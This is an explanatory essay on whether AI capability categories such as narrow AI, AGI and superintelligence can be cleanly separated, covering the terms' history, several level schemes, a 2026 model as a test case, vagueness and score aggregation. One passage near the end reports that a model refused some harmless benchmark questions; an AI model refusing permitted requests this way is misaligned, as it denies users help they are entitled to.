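# Whether AI capability categories can be cleanly separated

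## What are the usual stages of AI, and where did the names come from?

AI capability categories group artificial intelligence systems by what they can do. The best-known scheme has three categories, usually presented as successive stages. Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ considerably. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers prefer a longer series of numbered levels.

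The lines between these stages may not correspond to anything in the world. Abilities come in degrees, and a system may be far ahead of people in one subject and behind them in another. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected "a gradual, messy series of innovations and incremental improvements" that would blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. In his next sentence he wrote of machines "crossing the threshold of AGI". The two statements are compatible, since a machine could become AGI without there being an exact point at which it did. But anyone who has to decide whether a particular system has crossed the threshold needs a more definite boundary, and such decisions now come up in contracts, laws and the safety policies of AI companies.

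### Models, training, benchmarks and agents

Most present-day AI systems are built around a model, a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The function contains a great many adjustable numbers, and training sets them. A computer runs the model on examples or practice problems, measures how far each output falls short of the desired one, and changes the numbers slightly so that later outputs come closer. Developers don't program the model's skills by hand, so they often have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

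A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. People use it to compare models with one another and with humans who took the same test. The comparison with humans can mislead. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine with a given exam score cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can. Someone who passes a bar exam usually has many other skills that the exam doesn't test.

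An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over a series of steps. Software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools such as a web browser, reports the result of each action, and lets it choose the next one. A chatbot can explain how to book a flight, while an agent built on the same model might open the airline's website and buy the ticket. A system's capabilities therefore depend on its scaffold as well as its model.

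### The first uses of the names

The highest stage got its name first. The British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's idea to 1959 and notes that Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers.

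Good's definition is more demanding than his argument requires. The argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines, so it would apply equally to a machine that excelled at engineering but was bad at writing poetry.

Good hardly treats human-level AI as a stage in the paper. He mentions B. V. Bowden's remark on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, because the usual method of constructing human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could build one, a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

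The terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" come instead from the philosophy of mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used them for two claims about computers. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things.

Searle accepted the first claim and disputed the second with a thought experiment. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. If the rules are good enough, his answers cannot be told apart from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Some critics replied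 that the system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still understand nothing.

Whoever is right about that, the room and the native speaker answer equally well, so any difference between them is not one of ability. On Searle's view, a programmed computer could outperform every human at every task without having a mind, so his "strong AI" is not a level of performance that a system could reach by improving.

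Searle also addressed an objection that applies to capability categories generally. His critics had pointed out that understanding comes in degrees, and that whether someone understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He agreed, adding that he understood French less well than English and German less well than French. But he thought clear cases at each end were enough for his purpose: he understood English, and his adding machine understood nothing. That may be enough for a philosophical argument, but it is less help to a lawyer whose contract depends on a system in the middle.

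The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods molecule by molecule. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and automated armies would set off an uncontrollable arms race, and he needed a name for machines that could replace people in a war economy. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human intelligence, such as running a mine or planning a battle. He added that these systems did not have to be conscious.

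Gubrud did not expect AGI to stop at the human level. A machine does not tire, and its owners can copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling, so he thought a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability. He expected AI to develop through unfamiliar forms instead, "bypassing human equivalence".

The term spread only after other people had reinvented it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

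The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel objected to "strong AI" because Searle had given the phrase a specific philosophical meaning. He also thought its natural antonym, "weak AI", was needlessly insulting to existing systems such as IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

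The new name also distinguished AGI from systems like Deep Blue. The founders of AI research in the 1950s had seen little need for the word "general" because they were already aiming for breadth. According to Mitchell, "AGI" became popular among researchers who felt that their colleagues had lost sight of that goal and were teaching computers to master single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, told Scientific American that the term served as a pejorative, separating researchers doing meaningful work from everyone else. She notes that "narrow" projects such as game-playing later helped to advance machine intelligence. The distinction between narrow AI and AGI thus partly reflected a division between research programmes, and AGI's proponents did most of the naming.

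Goertzel himself had doubts about the word "general". He wrote that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", since any system will solve some kinds of problem better than others. He also distinguished how general an intelligence is from how great it is, whereas the three-stage picture puts both on one scale.

The current sense of "superintelligence" comes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, one version of which is dated December 1997, he used the word for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Such an intellect could run on a digital computer or consist of cultured brain tissue. In a mailing-list FAQ of August 1998, Bostrom also left open whether it would be conscious, which was the question that mattered to Searle.

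The standard has shifted a little with each wording. Good required superiority over any human, however clever, in "all" intellectual activities. Bostrom's early version required it in "practically every field". His later and better-known version, quoted by the educational site AISafety.info, describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A single weakness disqualifies a machine under Good's wording, whereas applying Bostrom's later version requires deciding which domains are of interest and how many exceptions "virtually" allows.

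### How the names became a series

In his early paper, Bostrom already placed superintelligence after human-level AI, considering how quickly it would arrive "once there is human-level artificial intelligence". "AGI" became the usual name for the lower of these two stages only later. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the vocabulary, reports that Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky endorsed "AGI" in 2011 as the emerging term for "real" AI. With "narrow AI" as the label for whatever came before AGI, three names from separate discussions could now be used as a sequence of stages.

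Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, counts 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. He finds that writers use "strong AI", "AGI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and interchangeably. Some of the definitions make sense only to a reader who already knows the series of stages. One describes superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Another uses "strong AI" as a joint name for AGI and superintelligence, and drops Searle's question about minds.

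Two later terms began as alternatives to the series. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the term to include systems that could change the world while lacking many human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the related point that terms such as "AGI" imply that human-like or sufficiently general systems deserve most of the concern. It notes that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, discussed machines that could fill any human function in an organisation as early as 1965, the year of Good's paper, and did so in purely economic terms.

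Even "transformative AI" has been defined as a middle stage in the series. Maas's collection includes a definition of it as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

The other term, "general-purpose AI", is used mainly in regulation, and it is a central category in the European Union's AI Act. One definition that Maas lists covers any system that can do, or be adapted to do, a variety of tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. The definition does not compare the system's skill with a human's, so a general-purpose AI can do all of those tasks rather badly and need not be an AGI. Systems of this kind already existed when the term entered the law.

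### What a definition is for, and what it rests on

Maas separates three purposes for which people define AI: to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. Legg and Goertzel were naming a research goal, and a rough name was enough to attract people to it. Karnofsky was deciding which developments deserved a funder's attention. A regulator has a harder task, because companies need to know whether a rule applies to them, preferably before they release a system.

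A badly chosen legal category can fail to cover what it was meant to, even when its wording is clear. Maas gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

Beneath the differences of purpose there is a difference in the kind of fact that settles whether a system belongs to a category. Four kinds are common:

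- Technique: how the system works or how its developers made it. A whole-brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces the workings of a brain in fine detail, belongs to its category however well or badly it performs.
- Ability: what the system can do, usually by comparison with people. Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence are of this kind. So are definitions that pick out one hazardous skill, such as breaking into computers, and ignore the rest.
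- Effect on the world: what happens once people use the system. Transformative AI is the standard example. Tests of the system alone cannot settle the matter, because the effect also depends on who adopts it and how fast.
- Resources used: how much computation, data or money went into the system. Some definitions of a "frontier model" set a minimum for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers spend on training, for example 10^26.

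Resources are the easiest of these to count, but they may be a poor guide to what people care about. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to Maas, computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

One system can fall on different sides of these lines. A program that only designs drugs is narrow by ability, but it might well count as transformative by effect if its drugs ended most infectious disease. The term "narrow AI" itself mixes two of the four. According to jasmi.news, "narrow" applies to systems that could perform only the single task their makers had trained them for, which describes both how a system was made and what it can do. A backgammon program is trained for one task and can do only that task.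 A language model's initial training also consists largely of one task, predicting the next piece of a text, but the model can afterwards translate, summarise and write computer code.

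## How do detailed level schemes decide where a system belongs?

The terms "narrow AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" came without rules for applying them to a particular system. Several research groups have since written explicit criteria, mostly by comparing AI systems with people. The groups disagree about which people and which abilities to compare, so their schemes can classify the same system differently.

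### A grid of performance and generality

The most influential scheme comes from Google DeepMind, where Shane Legg was one of its authors. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, examined nine earlier definitions and drew up six principles for a better one:

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A machine can be an AGI without thinking as humans do or being conscious, which sets aside the question Searle raised with his Chinese room.
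2. Count both generality and performance. A language model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong has breadth without enough skill.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Laws or public opposition might keep a machine out of a job that it could do well.
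5. Test on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score automatically.
6. Define a series of levels along the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The result is a grid whose rows rank performance. One column is for narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
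|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
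| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. From level 2 upwards, that group consists of adults who have the relevant skill, so the group for English writing excludes people who can't write English. A general system's level is the highest one it meets or exceeds on most tasks. In 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI. Their September 2025 revision still listed no Competent AGI.

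Several rival definitions of AGI fit different levels of the grid. Some researchers had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, and their standard corresponds to the Emerging level. Legg's older description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Competent AGI. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues match to the Exceptional level. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived might therefore agree on a system's level.

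The comparison with skilled adults is more demanding than it looks, because few people, if any, could match the median practitioner at most cognitive tasks. A typical accountant is near the median among accountants but would do badly against the median translator or chess player. A Competent AGI would thus have a broader range of skills than any ordinary human, although the level corresponds to many definitions of "human-level" AI.

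The percentiles give a fairly exact rule for one task but a much looser one across many, because Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks and leave the share that a system must pass as an open research question. In one passage they treat passing "the majority" of a future benchmark as enough, but shortly afterwards they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%. A system that reached the median on 60% of tasks would be Competent under the first reading and Emerging under the second.

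A system's level can be ambiguous even on a single task. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They add that it may be only Competent in ordinary use, since most users can't write the instructions that produce its best work. The higher rating fits the principle of judging potential, while the lower fits the principle of realistic testing.

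Autonomy has a separate scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does everything. From level 1 to level 5, AI serves as a tool for routine sub-tasks, a consultant that contributes when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads while a person gives guidance, and an agent that works without supervision. Greater capability makes the higher levels workable, but people still choose how much independence to allow. For example, someone could use an Expert AGI only to check grammar. Morris and colleagues therefore want to assess risk using both scales, since a capability level alone doesn't show how people use the system.

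### More degrees, and more boundaries

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. The narrow column includes both AlphaGo, which plays one board game, and a Waymo self-driving car, which has to plan routes, recognise obstacles and obey traffic rules.

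The objection applies to the grid more than to the idea behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be wide or narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replace the two columns with five degrees, plus a zero for systems that can do nothing:

- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games in general
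- G.3: several domains that call on different cognitive abilities
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks

They combine this rating with three others to form a profile of each system. The other three cover its autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its efficacy, meaning how much it can affect its surroundings. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both receive G.3, but Claude is one level higher on each of the other scales. The Waymo car is less general than either chatbot, at G.2, but has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the systems they rate.

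The extra degrees describe these differences better than "narrow" and "general" do, but they also raise new borderline questions. For example, whether a system has mastered most human cognitive domains depends on how someone counts domains, since law could be one domain or a dozen.

Another proposal, Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), argues for a "missing stage" between narrow AI and AGI, defined by how much a system still depends on settings chosen by humans. These settings, called hyperparameters, are choices that training doesn't make, such as the model's size or how strongly each example changes its numbers. In Kriuk's scheme, narrow systems have many hyperparameters, and automated systems tune them with another algorithm that has hyperparameters of its own. Adaptive systems need none, and general systems also form their own goals.

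This classification depends on technique as well as ability, and it replaces one disputed boundary with three. Kriuk presents the new definition as countable, but it also requires "competitive performance across a diverse distribution of tasks" without quantifying "competitive" or "diverse". Kriuk accepts that all current systems have hyperparameters set by humans.

### Scoring abilities one at a time

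Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a general system must master. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies a list. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its categories of ability come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding which results tend to rise and fall together. A cluster of related results suggests a broad underlying ability.

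Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". They published results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
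| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain divides into smaller abilities with their own points. Storage, for example, covers remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday, or applying a formatting rule that a user explained earlier in the week. Neither model earned any points for storage. Retrieval includes four points for not inventing facts, which a tester might check by asking about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened. Neither model earned those points either.

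The scheme specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand with the best materials available, which makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on the questions. However, two graders may arrive at different totals.

This scheme requires a score of 100% for AGI, which is a much sharper line than "most tasks". The line is also higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, not simply someone with a degree, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. Weighting the areas equally is also a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new memories. They recommend publishing the ten separate results along with the total.

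*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, also points out that the tests leave out autonomous action, but the definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough. It is therefore unclear whether a system would qualify if it answered every test question correctly but never took a useful step on its own.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. For each faculty, evaluators would give the system and a group of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage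 of people the system outperforms.

Morris and Legg also co-wrote this paper, but it compares systems with a different group of people. The new sample represents adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the earlier grid used adults skilled at the particular task. The median is therefore easier to reach. For example, a system might know more medicine than most adults with a secondary education but less than most doctors.

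Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark for AGI, but they hold that falling behind people in even one faculty shows that a system lacks human generality. The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggested that a system that fully outperformed humans across the list might be a superintelligence. The same ten measurements could therefore identify either AGI or superintelligence, depending on the percentile a system reaches.

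For now the scheme is mostly a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and much of the list had no good tests when the paper came out. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

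The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, designed its AI Capability Indicators for policymakers. The indicators use nine scales, including language, creativity, social interaction and the manipulation of objects. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes five levels for each scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information in a web search, and level 5 covers all aspects of the corresponding human ability. The OECD rated AI at level 2 or 3 on each scale in assessments it completed in November 2024.

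These ratings describe the best the field can do, so the language rating may reflect one system and the manipulation rating another. Experts use their judgement where tests are lacking. The OECD acknowledges that its scales sometimes compare AI with average humans and sometimes with experts. It offers level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Because two of the nine scales concern manipulation and robotics, that benchmark includes physical skills that Morris and colleagues deliberately leave out.

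### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI has ranked systems by the role they could fill. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had presented five levels to its staff. From lowest to highest, chatbots can converse, reasoners can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, agents can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, and innovators can help to invent things. Systems at the fifth level, called organisations, can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed its own technology at the first level, close to the second.

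The roles don't form a strict order, since a system might help to invent a drug without being able to run errands for several days. The third level also depends on the word "agent", for which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition. They note that OpenAI emphasises accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises a model's control over its own process and use of tools.

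### Where does GPT-6 Astra belong?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of September 2026, is a useful test case because people immediately disagreed about whether it was AGI. Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games on which earlier leading models had scored about 1%. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from the research and advisory firm Forrester, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark organisers' standard scaffold and 99.9% with an OpenAI scaffold that improved its memory. It also wrote its own software libraries during games.

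Most of the schemes place Astra above narrow AI and below superintelligence. It is at least Emerging in Morris and colleagues' general column, and at least G.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the degree they gave to ChatGPT-3.5. It does not qualify as a superintelligence because, by Forrester's account, it loses what it has learned when a session ends and collaborates unreliably. Kriuk's scheme would instead class the same model as narrow, since in Kriuk's view making models larger produces only "broader narrow intelligence" while people still choose the design and settings.

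Forrester called Astra "competent AGI", but Forrester's "competent" stage differs from the similarly named level 2 of the DeepMind grid. Forrester's stage requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. For level 2, Morris and colleagues require a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Astra could therefore meet Forrester's standard and still be only Emerging on the grid.

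ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence about the ability to learn new tasks, which Morris and colleagues consider essential. But 62.7% is a score on one benchmark, not a percentile among skilled adults, and it is weak evidence about the many tasks the benchmark omits. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Do we already have AGI?* that the models of the time had not reached the Competent level, citing their trouble with projects lasting more than a couple of days, visual navigation and learning from long experience. Astra may have closed some of those gaps, but without an agreed set of tasks nobody can settle whether it has closed enough of them to reach that level.

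Astra has no published AGI score; the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues gives figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. If Astra retains nothing between sessions and so scores zero for memory storage, its total cannot exceed 90%, and it is not an AGI under this definition. Its very strong result on ARC-AGI-3 might add very little to the total. The most similar item in the scheme is probably "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 scored zero on this item, but it is worth only one point.

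The two ARC-AGI-3 results also expose a disagreement about what to test. They differ by 37 percentage points, although the underlying model is the same. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including built-in tools, and compare it with people who had the same aids, so a scaffold that improves memory can count toward the score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe some uses of long inputs and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. They would have reason to discount the higher score as evidence of memory.

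Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile would vary even more with the setting. Astra has little direct effect on the world when it only answers questions in a chat window, and much more when a company lets it operate computers. The same model would get a higher efficacy rating in the second setting.

Other criteria cannot yet be applied to Astra with much confidence. The OECD published its levels almost two years before Astra and doesn't rate individual systems. A profile of the kind Burnell and colleagues propose would need human results for all ten faculties, including those that lacked good tests in March. Forrester's rating would make Astra an agent, level 3 on OpenAI's scale, because Forrester's stage includes carrying out related tasks over several days. Astra might also be an innovator, level 4, but it is unclear from the published description of that level whether a software library written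 to win a game would count as an innovation.

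## Why can the same system fall into several categories at once?

People disagreed about GPT-6 Astra partly because they used different schemes, but two difficulties would remain even if everyone used the same one. A category can be vague, with no exact point where it begins. A system can also have many abilities at different levels, so its category depends on how someone combines them. Setting a cut-off removes the vagueness, but combining the abilities requires deciding which of them matter.

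### Vagueness on a single scale

The classic illustration of vagueness is the sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap surely leaves a heap. But anyone who accepts both statements must also accept that a single grain is a heap, because the grains can be removed one at a time until only one is left.

The same argument works for AGI. Suppose a system does 1,000 kinds of work as well as a typical professional, and everyone agrees that it is an AGI. Losing one of those skills, such as translating Latin, would hardly change that. By this reasoning, the system would still be an AGI after losing all 1,000 skills one at a time.

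Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Some, including Timothy Williamson, hold that one grain does make the difference, although nobody can know which. Others think that "this is a heap" becomes gradually less true as the grains disappear. A third group counts the statement as definitely true only if it holds on every reasonable way of drawing the line. On that view, a pile is a borderline case if it is a heap on some reasonable definitions but not on others.

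The word "heap" is still useful under any of these views. As Searle argued about understanding, a word can have clear cases at each end despite a blurred middle. A pocket calculator is clearly not an AGI, and a machine that outperformed every human expert at every mental task would clearly be at least an AGI. For the systems in between, people can agree on a cutoff, as lawmakers do when they set a voting age.

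Heaps are a fairly simple case because whether something is a heap depends mostly on one quantity, the number of grains. Ludwig Wittgenstein described a different kind of looseness in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked what all games have in common and found no single feature. Chess has a winner, but there is none when a child throws a ball against a wall. Card games and tennis both take skill, but different kinds. Games resemble one another through overlapping similarities, as family members do in build, eye colour or walk.

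"AGI" may be a family-resemblance term. People associate it with wide knowledge, quick learning, lasting memory and independent action, and two systems might each have three of these traits but lack a different one. Nobody can settle which is closer to AGI by measuring a single quantity, because the two systems differ in which traits they have.

### Combining several abilities

Much depends on how ability scores are combined. Suppose there are only four abilities, and testers have measured each one perfectly as a percentile among humans. System X scores 95, 95, 95 and 10, while System Y scores 60 on all four.

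| Rule | System X | System Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 73.75 | 60 | X |
| Geometric mean | about 54 | 60 | Y |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | Y |
| Share of abilities above the 90th percentile | 75% | 0% | X |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by four, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. X would stay ahead even if its lowest score were zero. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, which penalises a very low score much more heavily. X would need to raise its weakest score from 10 to just over 15 to match Y. The minimum uses only the lowest score, so X's three high scores have no effect on it.

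The arithmetic mean also depends on the weights. If the weak ability counts for a share *w* of the total, X's average is 95 − 85*w*, which falls below 60 once *w* exceeds about 41%. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because someone could split one of X's strong abilities into two and count it twice. Averaging percentiles also assumes that equal differences represent equal improvements. Percentiles only show rank, so the step from 50 to 60 may represent much less improvement than the step from 89 to 99.

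The appropriate rule depends on how the system will be used. A company that can give the fourth kind of task to a person may prefer X. But if every job needs all four abilities, X's weakness in the fourth could make it fail every job.

The level schemes also depend on this choice. If a general system's level is the highest one that it reaches on most abilities, X is at the 90th-percentile level and Y is only at the 50th. If the system must reach the level on every ability, Y stays at the 50th and X drops below it. The two rules give definite but conflicting answers about X, so X is not a borderline case in the way that a small pile of sand is a borderline heap.

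The problem arises only when each system is better than the other at some ability. A system that scored at least 95 on every ability would rank above Y under all four rules and any choice of weights.

### Does generality depend on the mix of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this dependence into a mathematical argument. He treats "this system is an AGI" as an incomplete statement, like "this town is nearby". To complete it, someone has to specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up (which he calls a task distribution), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computation and other resources.

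His definition has nine requirements, including learning new tasks, coping with small changes and giving accurate estimates of confidence. The most basic is breadth. A system has breadth if, on a task drawn at random from the distribution, its chance of reaching a pass mark θ is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the highest failure rate allowed.

Suppose δ is 5%, and X passes every task that uses only its three strong abilities but fails every task that requires its weak one, interpreting photographs. X then has breadth in an office where 2% of tasks involve photographs, but not in a warehouse where 40% do.

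Majumdar proves his central theorem with two more extreme distributions, one containing a single task that the system does well and the other a single task that it does badly. These are odd tests of generality, particularly since he introduced the breadth requirement to exclude systems with only one skill. A high score on one task also doesn't show that a system meets his other requirements, such as performing better with tools. The office and warehouse examples are realistic mixtures of tasks, so they support the conclusion about breadth more convincingly.

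He also argues that "arbitrarily small perturbations" of the distribution can stop a system from counting as an AGI. But his proof uses a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate, δ. If δ is 5%, a system that passes every task in the original distribution loses its breadth only when tasks it fails make up more than 5% of the new distribution. If it already fails 4%, an increase of slightly more than one percentage point is enough. Tiny shifts therefore matter only to systems already close to the limit, as with any cut-off.

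Another theorem covers every possible distribution of tasks. A system's lowest average score across them equals its score on its weakest task, because one possible distribution contains only that task. This is the minimum rule again. A system can still qualify under every distribution. With a pass mark of 50, Y passes in the office, the warehouse and anywhere else that uses the same four abilities. Task frequencies matter for X because its abilities are uneven. For both systems, the result depends on which abilities are listed, since Y might score 5 on a fifth ability that nobody had thought to include.

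Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, to argue that no program could correctly decide for every possible system whether it is an AGI. This application is doubtful because the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas his definition gives each system a limited budget. If the list of tasks is also finite, a tester could in principle try them all. Even if the theorem applies, it only rules out a method that works for every possible system, so people might still be able to judge a particular one.

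He concludes that predicting a date for AGI is a "category error" unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and the scoring. That is too strong for ordinary conversation, where people usually have a rough mixture of tasks in mind, such as the mental work people are paid to do. But it is a fair warning about disputes in which each side means a different mixture.

### How uneven are current models?

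If real systems resembled Y, the choice of rule would matter little. Current models are uneven, though some much more so than others.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The paper reports ordinary accuracy and an estimate of how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row to a group, with four attempts at each variant.

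GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, with 97.8% for single attempts and 92.4% for runs of 16. If its errors had been scattered at random, the second figure would have been about 70%, so Astra must have failed repeatedly on the same few questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on runs of 16, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on single attempts and slightly behind on runs of 16. Those differences are within the margin of error, but they illustrate how a ranking can depend on whether a user needs one success or consistent success.

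Human volunteers were most accurate on questions about images (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The order was reversed for the models, which averaged 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models.

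Kelly and colleagues used somewhat different sets of questions for people and models in this comparison, so only the order of the categories is comparable. They also chose questions that at least one model on an earlier panel had answered incorrectly. The benchmark therefore shows that these weaknesses exist, but not how often they would appear in everyday use. The models were also not worse than people overall. Individual volunteers averaged 90.8% on the final questions, below the best models' single-attempt scores, although the volunteers saw only one variant from each group.

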